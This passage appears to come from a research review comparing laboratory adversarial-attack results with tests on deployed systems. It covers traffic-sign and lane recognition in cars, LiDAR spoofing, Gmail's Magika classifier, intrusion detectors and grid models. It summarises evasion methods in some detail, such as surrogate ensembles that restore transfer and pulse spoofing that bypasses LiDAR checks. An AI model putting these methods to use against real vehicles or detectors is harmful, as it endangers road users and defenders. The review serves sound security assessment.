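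*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on the 14-bus grid, found that controllers struggled when an adversary was present. It also describes the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. Real grids could be more or less vulnerable than the test cases. They have many more components to attack, but they also have automatic protection that can absorb some disturbances. The 2023 review of smart-grid models notes that this protection may weaken some attacks without any special defence.

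### Real-time simulators and hardware

A real-time simulator calculates the state of a grid as fast as the real grid would change, so researchers can connect physical equipment to it. *Experimental Impact Analysis of Cyberattacks in Power Systems using Digital Real-Time Testbeds* (2023) connected one to a commercial protection relay, a device that disconnects a line when the current is too high. The simulator turned its calculated voltages and currents into electrical signals for the relay, and the relay's decision went back into the simulation. The researchers then blocked or altered messages, but the setup had no machine-learning model to attack.

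*A Learning Assisted Method for Uncovering Power Grid Generation and Distribution System* (2023) used a learned model as the attacker. The model trained on a 14-bus grid until it found sequences of switching commands that changed the demand without raising an alarm. The researchers then ran these sequences together with false sensor data on a real-time simulator. This is evidence that machine learning can help plan an attack on a grid, not that someone can fool a grid's own models.

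*Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) tests a learned protection system that adjusts the thresholds at which ordinary voltage protection acts. The attacker falsifies the temperature readings of internet-connected heating and cooling systems near the least stable bus. The systems switch on or off in response, which changes the actual demand on the grid. The attacker and the defender trained against each other, and the researchers then used a setup with hardware to check that the defence could run in real time. The mathematical guarantee that the defence can counter any strategy of this attacker holds only within the researchers' model of the contest. The attacker disturbs the grid and does not compute adversarial examples against the protection system.

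Only tests of this kind can show whether an attack is fast enough to use. HKD-ACPA needed about 1.2 seconds to prepare each set of false readings. That might be fast enough against a control centre that collects readings every few seconds, although the attacker would also have to collect the local readings and deliver the false ones within the same cycle. The attack would be far too slow against a protection relay that acts within milliseconds.

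These tests used little real utility data. The Texas records supplied realistic demand figures, but researchers calculated the voltages and flows from them on model grids. The literature search on energy focused on electricity grids and did not look specifically for forecasting tests on utility data or for tests in the oil, gas and nuclear industries, so such tests may well exist.

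## What has been tested in transport?

Researchers have tested attacks on commercial products more often in road vehicles than in the other sectors, because they can rent a car, whereas few grid operators would give them access to a control centre. The usual target is traffic-sign recognition, in which a camera behind the windscreen films the road and a neural network finds and reads the signs. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered it, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Some cars only show the sign to the driver, while others can also respond to it automatically.

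An attacker can make a car miss a road sign, detect one that isn't there, or mistake one sign for another. Success rates for these goals can't be compared directly.

### The first attacks on signs

Eykholt and colleagues were the first to examine how well sign classifiers resist such attacks, according to *The Outline of Deception* (2025). They misled the recognition system by putting printed black-and-white stickers on traffic signs.

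Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) took the attack onto the road in *Rogue Signs*. They stuck printed posters to a pole, filmed them through the windscreen while driving towards them at about 10 mph, and ran every fifth frame through their own classifier, which they knew completely. The classifier gave the answer they wanted in 95.74% of the frames for an altered traffic sign, 95.24% for a sign designed from scratch and 56.60% for an altered logo. The paper's summary gives only the figure "in excess of 95%". These rates exclude frames in which the program didn't detect a sign. The experiment tested an academic model on video and did not involve the car's own electronics.

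*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the sign recognition built into a production car. The team, from the car-electronics supplier Harman, altered speed limit signs in shades of grey so that the changes could pass for wear or sun damage. They had no access to the car's model and expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on it, so they screened the signs before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, filmed them from different angles and distances, and ran the images through a second classifier. About 100 fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the original sign. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove the car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

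Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the system gave a wrong speed limit or froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, which a study of hiding attacks would count as a success.

The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so it overstates how often an altered sign would fool this car. This overstatement matters less for judging the threat, because an attacker could screen signs in the same way and needs only one that works. However, the attacker would have to drive the same model of car past the signs to find it.

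### Thirty combinations on four cars

The 2019 test covered one car of an unnamed make. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years for a study they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They list five candidates from well-known brands but, by agreement with the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested.

The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the team tested three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), each prepared on two surrogate models, giving 30 combinations in total. The team had no knowledge of the cars' own models.

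Nobody had published the code for the three attacks, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. Under the original papers' test conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so flaws in the rebuilt versions are unlikely to explain the results.

The team drove each car towards the sign three times per combination, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit at the moment of passing, because these cars show a new limit only once they reach the sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

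| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two combinations that worked did so in all three runs, and each hid the stop sign from the car that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. That car still detected every altered speed-limit sign. The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. FTE had the best published record, including a success on one unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

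The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things. The published rates come from academic models and generally count the share of video frames with a wrong answer, while the new rate is based on whether a car's display failed. Three runs are also very few. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three one time in eight, so a single zero is weak evidence. Twenty-eight zeros without one partial success are much better evidence that most of these attacks didn't work under these conditions.

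The low speed probably helped the cars, because hiding a sign for longer may well be harder. At 5 mph, a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes sales of all five brands on their list, but they tested cars from only four. Leaving out the untested brand reduces the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. The estimate also assumes that every model a brand sells has the same system.

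### The memory effect

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team tested what the cars do after detecting a sign. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, and removed it. After another 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the empty spot.

In every trial, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had been, even if it had been out of view for a minute. They displayed a speed limit as they passed that place, and kept a stop sign on the display until then. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of it going out of view.

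This memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose a car has m moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and the attack fools the model at moment i with probability pᵢ. If the moments are independent,

- chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ
- chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment, because the car stores the sign after one correct detection. With ten moments and a 90% chance of success at each, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Faking a sign takes only one success, so even a 10% chance at each of the ten moments gives a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, that the car stores the fake.

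In practice, the outcomes at successive moments are not independent, because a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably still fool it at 19. If the outcome were the same at all ten moments, the attacks would succeed 90% and 10% of the time, the same rates as for a car with no memory. The true rates should lie between these and the rates calculated by assuming independence.

The number of moments is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate it as m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. At 30 mph and a detection distance of 30 metres, a car that needs one second has about two moments, and an attack with a 90% chance of success at each hides the sign 79% of the time. If the car needs only a single frame of 0.05 seconds, it has about 45 moments, and the same attack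 hides the sign less than 1% of the time. The experiment showed that one second is enough to store a detection but did not test shorter times.

The team recalculated the success of the three attacks, averaging over this range of times and over speeds of 25 to 35 mph. They had printed altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors and run academic models on the video. The table compares the share of frames in which each attack worked with the estimated chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach.

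| Attack | Frames, known model | Whole approach, known model | Frames, six other models | Whole approach, six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. An average success rate across all distances can therefore mislead, because the frames at close range are enough for the car to detect and store the sign.

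However, a stop sign that first appears on the display seven metres away may be of little use to the driver, because a car at 30 mph covers that distance in about half a second. The recalculation still counts the attack as a failure, because the car detected the sign before passing it. The low figures in the table therefore probably understate the danger for stop signs.

The memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed on the road. The one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call the memory a potential major factor, which seems right. They couldn't explain why this one car was so easy to fool with attacks that had transferred poorly between academic models, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that new model designs take a long time to reach production cars.

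The team did not try to fake signs on the cars, so the case that faking a sign is easier than hiding one rests on calculation. SIB has one version for hiding signs and another for faking them. The hiding version looked better when judged by individual frames. With the memory included, the estimated success rates for the six other models were 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one.

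### DiffSign and the 97%

In November 2025, a second study tested fake signs on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, called DiffSign. Two of the researchers had also worked on the NDSS study.

DiffSign makes its fakes with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. The attacker describes a sign but replaces the part that people rely on, for example by asking for a painted ghost instead of the word "STOP". The attack then adjusts the program's starting noise and one of its text inputs to minimise

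L = Lₛ + λ · L_d

The detection term L_d is large when a surrogate detector's score for the target sign falls below its threshold. The similarity term Lₛ is large when the picture doesn't match the description of the disguise. λ balances the two. In digital tests with fake stop signs, the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time with both terms and 0.9% without the detection term. Without the similarity term, it succeeded 88.6% of the time, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture, which would ruin the disguise.

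Stable Diffusion's training data contains few Chinese speed limit signs, so fakes of these signs initially succeeded only 14.6% of the time. Generating them from a picture of the real sign instead of random noise raised the rate to 82.5%.

The disguise works only partly. Among 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people who saw it by the road would probably find it odd, even if they didn't take it for a sign.

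For the commercial test, Ma and colleagues used two cars from leading brands. They placed the fakes in front of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario. They counted the attack as successful if a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning appeared on one of the car's displays, which happened in 97% of the passes.

The paper doesn't give the number of scenarios or the total number of passes. Three scenarios would make 30 passes, and 29 successes would be 96.7%, which rounds to the reported 97%. Two cars with two positions each would make 40 passes, which fits less well because 39 successes would be 97.5%, normally rounded to 98%. If the total was about this size, a single pass changes the result by around three percentage points. Driving the same car past the same poster repeatedly on one afternoon is also weaker evidence than testing with different posters,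 cars and weather. Still, the attack worked reliably in the conditions tested.

The memory effect alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 97% and 6.67%. Ma and colleagues moved each car away from the site after every pass and made sure its memory was clear, so a fake from one pass could not count again in the next. But a car with such a memory could still store a fake after one brief detection within a pass. With five independent moments, an attack that works half the time at each would fake a sign 97% of the time and hide one only 3% of the time.

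The fake sign may not have needed the memory to work, though. Ma and colleagues do not report whether their two cars have it. On video from outdoor tests, the fake 5 km/h sign fooled the surrogate detector in 98% of frames and another type of detector in 84%, so it would probably have worked on many cars without the memory. The studies also used different attacks, signs and cars. The memory probably explains part of the gap, because it makes hiding signs harder, and DiffSign's strength probably explains another part. Separating the two effects would require hiding and faking the same sign on the same cars, using the same method.

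The 97% also measures only what appeared on a display, and neither production car had to brake in the road test. In a separate simulation, a self-driving car stopped for a DiffSign stop sign in all ten runs and never for three earlier kinds of fake. It detected some of the earlier fakes, but only at short range, too late to affect its decision. A false 5 km/h limit on the dashboard distracts a driver who still controls the speed, but a car that obeys it automatically could cause a rear-end collision. An ordinary counterfeit sign would probably have the same effect on the car, but other drivers would be more likely to notice and report it.

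Most of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested worked poorly. Three were programs that look for adversarial patches. The one that blocked the attack best reduced its success rate to 44%, but the model then detected only 4% of real signs. With another, the model still detected 97% of real signs, but the attack's success rate was 83%. A fourth program, which checks whether a picture's meaning fits the model's answer, caught fakes without text but not those with text. Because the system remembers signs it has detected, a defence against fake signs has to work at every moment, while a defence against hiding real signs needs to work only once.

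A car could use a map to reject an implausible sign reading, such as a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition combine camera readings with data from a map or any other source.

### Lane-keeping and Tesla's reply

Lane-keeping systems steer the car, so a wrong output has a direct physical effect. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road made Tesla's commercial driver-assistance system steer a car into the oncoming lane. Morgulis and colleagues noted the same year that nobody had yet demonstrated this in real driving conditions, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work in normal traffic.

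Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override the system with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. That is reasonable if an attentive driver sees the car drift, but it would not apply to a car without a driver. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised the findings as "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post.

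The same research included an image that turned on the windscreen wipers. Tesla objected that the researchers had shown it on a television directly in front of the windscreen, a situation no driver would encounter. The researchers had also steered a car with a wireless gamepad after breaking into its computer, which was ordinary hacking rather than an attack on a model. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability in updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported it.

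Later lane tests have mostly used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), researchers projected bright stripes onto a miniature road and moved a Comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, along it. The program misidentified the stripes as lane markings and shifted the drivable area into the opposing lane. Brighter stripes caused this error earlier. This is a testbed result because, although the device was a real product, the road was a model and there was no car to steer.

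*LanEvil* (2024) tested openpilot with a simulated car on simulated roads, though it describes the test as an evaluation on commercial systems. The study covers misleading road features such as tyre marks, which may occur without any attacker. It counts a success when the car moves more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. A shift of that size might take a car to the edge of a narrow lane, but on a motorway the car would usually stay well inside the markings. In the tyre-mark cases, however, the simulated car hit a wall.

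### Laser ranging

Many self-driving vehicles rely on LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. If an attacker's laser delivers a false pulse after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor can record an object at 15 metres instead. Attackers can use such pulses to add nonexistent objects to the sensor's data or overwrite the echoes from real ones.

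This is often an attack on the sensor more than on the model. If all of a parked car's points disappear from the data, even a perfect model can't detect the car. The effect is still evasion, but retraining the model wouldn't fix it.

In earlier LiDAR spoofing tests, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was within 15 metres. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that could find and follow a car's LiDAR from 110 metres away. With the car driving at 60 km/h, they removed objects from the LiDAR's data in at least 96% of attempts, until the car was 20 metres away. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, so a car that detected an obstacle only then would have almost no margin to stop.

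Some newer LiDARs accept only echoes that match the timing pattern of their own pulses. The team bypassed this check by sending pulses so rapidly that some matched the pattern by chance, which required partial knowledge of how the sensor scans. This version succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. Both attacks assume a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height.

In a separate test, the researchers removed an object as large as an SUV from the data of a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program, and the vehicle crashed into a mock car. They limited the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage, according to the project page by Sato and colleagues. The attack has therefore blinded a sensor at 60 km/h and caused a crash at 5 km/h, but no single test has shown both. The LiDARs were commercial products, but the self-driving vehicle was experimental rather than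 a carmaker's model or a robotaxi.

Attackers may not need a laser to fool LiDAR. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), electromagnetic interference hid objects from a moving vehicle's LiDAR more than 80% of the time, although the vehicle drove below 10 km/h and the attacker had to stay within 4 metres. In one scenario, the attacker's car followed closely behind the target, which drivers might notice but would hardly find suspicious. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used flat mirrors to redirect the LiDAR's beams, adding false obstacles or concealing real ones. They showed that the false data could disrupt Autoware's object detection and cause hazardous driving.

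Other attacks target the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which it gets by matching LiDAR data to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, for three common positioning methods in tests on ground vehicles. Errors this large could take a vehicle off the road even if the attack doesn't hide any objects from it.

Such attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, because the remaining genuine data were enough to find the right position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (March 2026) presented a version that changes the false points over time and works better in those places. They also propose a defence that compares the position calculated from LiDAR data with one calculated from the vehicle's motion sensors. If the LiDAR data indicate a sideways jump of four metres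 that the motion sensors didn't record, the vehicle can reject the LiDAR position. They report that this detected the attacks accurately and reduced the error. The defence seems practical, because autonomous vehicles commonly have these sensors already and a laser can't easily falsify their readings.

A successful attack on a sensor doesn't always lead to an accident. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, removing an object from LiDAR data leads to a collision if the vehicle gives LiDAR more weight than its other sensors, the attack continues without interruption, and the hidden object is close and moving. A vehicle that gives equal weight to its cameras might still brake. This is another reason not to treat the 96% as a crash rate.

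The literature search on transport covered road vehicles but not rail, shipping, aviation or traffic signals. It also did not cover carmakers' responses after 2019, so relevant tests and responses may well exist.

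## Why do laboratory success rates mislead about deployed systems?

The traffic-sign attacks that worked about half the time in their original papers mostly failed on real cars, probably in part because the cars keep detected signs in memory. Similar gaps appear in other fields for other reasons. The best measurements come from email, image services and computer networks, where researchers can build or get access to something close to the real system more easily than in an industrial plant.

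### Altered numbers and altered objects

Most attack code changes the numbers that enter a model. A real attacker has to change whatever those numbers describe, such as a network packet, a casting or the flow in a pipe, and there may be no change that produces the exact numbers the attack requires.

An intrusion detector, for example, usually calculates features from the packets in a connection, such as the longest packet length and the average. Suppose a connection has packets of 100, 100 and 400 bytes, and the attack requires a longest packet of 500 bytes with the average still at 200. Padding the third packet to 500 bytes raises the average to about 233. To bring it back to 200, the attacker would have to cut the other two packets to 50 bytes each, which might remove the content that does the harm. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against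 ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that attackers can't directly set some features, because they describe the target machine's replies.

Reviews of the research can miss this problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded studies that altered the original object before a program converted it into a table. The 53 studies they reviewed therefore show what happens when someone edits the table. Even the studies that respect the relations between columns don't necessarily show that anyone could produce the traffic or part that the edited table describes.

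*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of the extra difficulty. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's type, then sends the file to a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the PDF may go to the wrong scanner and get through. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end.

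When the researchers could change any of these bytes, five changes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files, but some of those files might no longer have opened. When they changed only bytes that a file can do without, such as comments in a PDF, they needed 13. (The first figure covers 113 file types and the second only seven, so the comparison is loose.)

An attacker can easily add eight bytes to a file, because most file formats have spare room. A pressure reading has no such room, so attacking a plant is probably much harder. In the tests on SWaT recordings described earlier, a standard attack failed every time once it had to obey the process rules.

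### Surrogates that differ from the target

Nasr and colleagues trained copies of Magika on similar data to measure how often adversarial examples computed on one copy would fool another. With ten changed bytes, the examples succeeded 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters. These conditions favoured the attacker, since the copies had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data.

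Attacks transfer less well when the surrogate and the target have different architectures. In image tests by Alecci and colleagues, many calculated attacks almost stopped working in that case. Crude edits, such as covering part of the picture with a black square, then became relatively more useful. Overall, the crude edits beat the calculated attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task.

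The balance of the training data also affected how easily attacks succeeded. When four-fifths of the target's training pictures belonged to one class, it was easy to make the target mistake a picture of the rarer class for the common one, but very hard to do the reverse. If the same were true in an industrial plant, where faults are rare, an intruder could easily make a fault look like normal operation. But the experiment used photographs of men and women, and the result may not hold for data from equipment such as pumps.

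The target's design affects how often attacks succeed, even when the attacker knows everything about it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of network intrusion detectors. On average, attacks succeeded more often against networks with more layers. The success rate also rose with the number of features above about 30. A rate measured on a five-layer detector with 123 features is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a detector with fewer layers and 30 features.

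### Compression, resizing and the price of a query

*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom, 2025) examined attacks on cloud image classifiers. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but many researchers had tested on their own computers and given the attacker advantages that a real service wouldn't.

A customer normally sends a service a compressed JPEG, and the service shrinks the picture before its model classifies it. In the local tests, the attack changed the picture after both steps. JPEG compression can discard part of a fine perturbation. Shrinking can discard most of the original pixels, so changing those pixels has no effect, and an attack that estimates gradients gets a gradient of zero for them. Some attack code also sent brightness values below 0 or above 255, which a service would reject.

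Wu and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 pictures, first against local models and then against an online service. One attack, SimBA, succeeded about 5% of the time in both settings, but the other two did significantly worse against the service. The researchers had built the service themselves around standard models, so the results show how reaching a model through a realistic online service affects attacks, but they don't come from a commercial product.

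Industrial data go through similar steps. If a data historian stores only every tenth reading, false values in the other nine never reach a model that uses the stored data. An experimenter who starts from the stored file would not notice this.

Queries also take time and money. A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds per query. An attack that sends 1,000 queries one after another would therefore take 8 to 33 minutes on the cloud service. At about $1 per 1,000 queries, a researcher would pay $1,000 to attack 1,000 pictures, but an attacker who needs only one picture would pay $1. Price is therefore a stronger reason for researchers to test locally than for an attacker to give up.

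An outsider may be unable to query a plant's detector at all. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an intruder with enough access to see the detector's answers could try changes until one worked, without calculating any gradients. They describe a published workaround in which the attacker looks for hints in response times, processor load and dropped packets. These hints are unreliable because the signals also change with ordinary traffic.

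### Detectors that change overnight

An attacker needs time to turn knowledge of a model into working false inputs, and the operator may retrain the model in the meantime. To test the effect of retraining, elShehaby and Matrawy built three intrusion detectors and gave the attacker complete knowledge of them on one day. They then used that day's gradients to attack versions retrained once and twice on newer data. The table gives the share of attack records each detector found when the attacker used projected gradient descent.

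| Detector | No evasion | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The retraining data contained no adversarial examples, so most of this recovery came without any special defence. But after two days the fully connected network still missed about one attack record in seven, whereas it had missed almost none before the evasion attack.

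The convolutional network's row also shows how a headline drop in accuracy can overstate an attack's success at evading detection. The same-day attack cut the network's accuracy from 99.7% to 58.4%, but the detector still found 92% of the attack records. Most of the errors were false alarms, as it now flagged about 75% of normal traffic. The researchers had altered the normal records too, which an intruder trying to stay hidden has no reason to do.

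The experiment covered only three days of recorded data, and the attacker edited features instead of packets. The attacker also didn't try to find a perturbation that would survive retraining, for instance by computing it on several versions of the detector. If a plant operates steadily, retraining might produce nearly the same detector each time, and an old attack would then keep more of its effect. Retraining should affect attacks that don't use gradients even less. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy describe one that adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, although they warn that this can make the traffic easier to detect.

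### What happens after the wrong output

Causing a model to misclassify an input has no effect unless the rest of the system acts on the model's output. Gmail, for example, has other filters that don't depend on Magika. When Nasr and colleagues tested the whole service, it rejected a file whose name ended in .exe. It also seemed to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it.

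To get past these filters, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed, removed the .pdf ending and altered the file so that older file-type programs would also misidentify it. They tested it on the live Gmail service with Google's permission, and Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. But they describe only one such file, so there is no success rate for the whole chain to compare with the 90% for Magika alone. The attachment also arrives without a file ending. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but other computers might not recognize its type, and some recipients might not open it.

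Other equipment in a plant can also reduce an attack's effect. Suppose an attack hides a rising tank level from an anomaly detector 90% of the time, and a separate float switch stops the pump in 95% of cases. If the two are independent, the tank overflows in 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of attempts. If the float switch sends its signal through the same compromised network, the intruder may be able to falsify both signals, and the calculation no longer holds. An experimenter who edits a file of recorded readings can measure only how often the attack fools the detector.

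### Faults in the recordings

Some of the error comes from the benchmarks. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the network recording that the retrained detectors learned from, stores thousands of numbers as text and contains a few extreme values. Four of its millions of records have a longest reply packet of around 6,000 bytes, while nearly all the others are below 1,500. Other researchers found errors in its features and labels and published a corrected version, which elShehaby and Matrawy used for their 2,200 configurations. The retraining experiment used the original with elShehaby and Matrawy's own corrections, so its results can't be compared directly with those from the 2,200 configurations.

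The 53,900 attack rows in the SWaT recordings come from only 36 attacks on one small plant, so the rows are not separate tests.

Long attacks also count for more than short ones. If one attack lasted ten hours, it would supply two-thirds of the attack rows, and a detector that found it but missed the other 35 attacks could still have a recall of 67%. The literature search did not cover audits of the SWaT and WADI labels or sensors, so researchers may well have documented other faults.

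### One alarm, full marks

Some studies of anomaly detectors use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If the detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. The following invented series lasts ten seconds and includes an attack from second 4 to second 9.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
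| Attack under way | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Actual alarm | | yes | | | | | | | yes | |
| Alarm as scored after adjustment | | yes | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

The detector gave a false alarm at second 2 and didn't flag the attack until its last second. Without adjustment, it detected one of the six attack seconds (17%) and one of its two alarms was correct (50%), for an F1 score of 0.25. With adjustment, all six attack seconds count as detected, and six of its seven alarms count as correct (86%). The F1 score rises to 0.92, although the detector is the same and the tank may already have overflowed by the time it flagged the attack.

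The effect is much larger in recordings with long attacks. The 36 SWaT attacks last about 25 minutes each on average. A "detector" that ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random in 1% of all seconds is almost certain to raise at least one during an attack of that length. If all the attacks were that long, its adjusted recall would be practically 100%. With about 3,960 false alarms against 53,900 credited rows, its precision would be 93% and its F1 score about 0.96. Without adjustment, the same alarms would have an F1 score of about 0.02.

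The rule has a sensible basis, since an operator may need only one alarm to start looking for an intruder. But it would be clearer to report how many of the 36 attacks the detector found, how long it took to find each one and how many false alarms it raised per day.

In attack studies, point adjustment can make a successful evasion look like a failed one. Suppose the detector had raised an alarm in all six seconds of the attack, and the attacker then found a way to suppress the first five alarms. The adjusted score would not change, even though a five-second delay might be all the attacker needed.

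### Limits made for pictures

Perturbation limits taken from image research can make little sense for data from an industrial plant. A valve's status, for example, might be recorded as 0 for closed and 1 for open. With a limit of 0.1, an attack could change a closed valve's reading to 0.1, but a simple open-or-closed signal can only be 0 or 1. The smallest possible change is therefore 1, ten times the limit.

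A flow meter has the opposite problem, because changes within the limit can add up. If an attacker makes a meter read 10 litres a minute too low for two hours, 1,200 litres go unrecorded. If the false readings instead alternate between 10 litres a minute too high and 10 too low, the error in the total stays close to zero. Both attacks change each reading by the same amount, so they count as equally strong in a benchmark that limits only the largest change.

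Laboratory tests also differ from industrial use in the task the model performs. Of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues found in the 53 studies they reviewed, 58 targeted classifiers, while many industrial models forecast quantities such as a reading or demand. Physical systems and connected devices were part of a miscellaneous group of only five studies, which also included advertising clicks and access control.

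### When benchmarks understate the risk

Limiting the perturbation can also make attackers look weaker than they are. Nasr and colleagues counted changed bytes to compare defences, but note that a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as useful to a criminal as one with ten, if it still works. With no limit on the number of changes, their attack fooled Magika on every file while keeping the file format valid. As described earlier, an intruder in a waterworks has similar freedom.

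Commercial image services have failed against obvious changes to a picture. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that simple edits, such as rotating a picture or adding noise, worked about 50% of the time against Amazon's service and nearly always against those of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai.

Small perturbations worked too. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used them to make Google's service give a wrong answer they had chosen, even though the service returned only part of its model's output. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports a success rate above 90% on the same four companies' services, with only two queries per picture.

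These results are old, and the companies have probably changed their models since. Still, the results make it hard to treat the work of Wu and colleagues as proof that cloud services are safe. Wu and colleagues showed that certain query attacks work less well through a realistic connection, but they did not test transfer attacks or large, obvious edits.

Nasr and colleagues also found a way to raise the low transfer rate for Magika, which was to train several surrogates instead of one and look for changes that fooled all of them at once. Adding even one surrogate noticeably improved the attack, and with many it worked nearly as well as an attack that used the target's own parameters. They then hid from the attacker exactly which parts of each file the target read. This made transfer from a single surrogate much harder, but using groups of up to 4,096 surrogates brought the success rate back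 above 90%.

Transfer can therefore succeed against a realistic target, at least for an attacker with enough computing power. The evidence for this comes from tests on 1,130 files, which were separate from the delivery through Gmail. The researchers needed no surrogate for Gmail because it used the same Magika parameters that Google had published. The transfer tests also assumed that the attacker knew Magika's design and could collect similar training data, and the researchers gathered 20 million files for their surrogates. An attacker might do something similar against a widely sold detector with open-source parts, but probably not against one trained on a single plant's readings.

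Google has since changed the model in Gmail to scramble the bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method, before the neural network processes them. Against this version, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with 512 surrogates and 50 changed bytes. The researchers don't claim that the change stops an attacker who gets the key or can send the service a very large number of queries.

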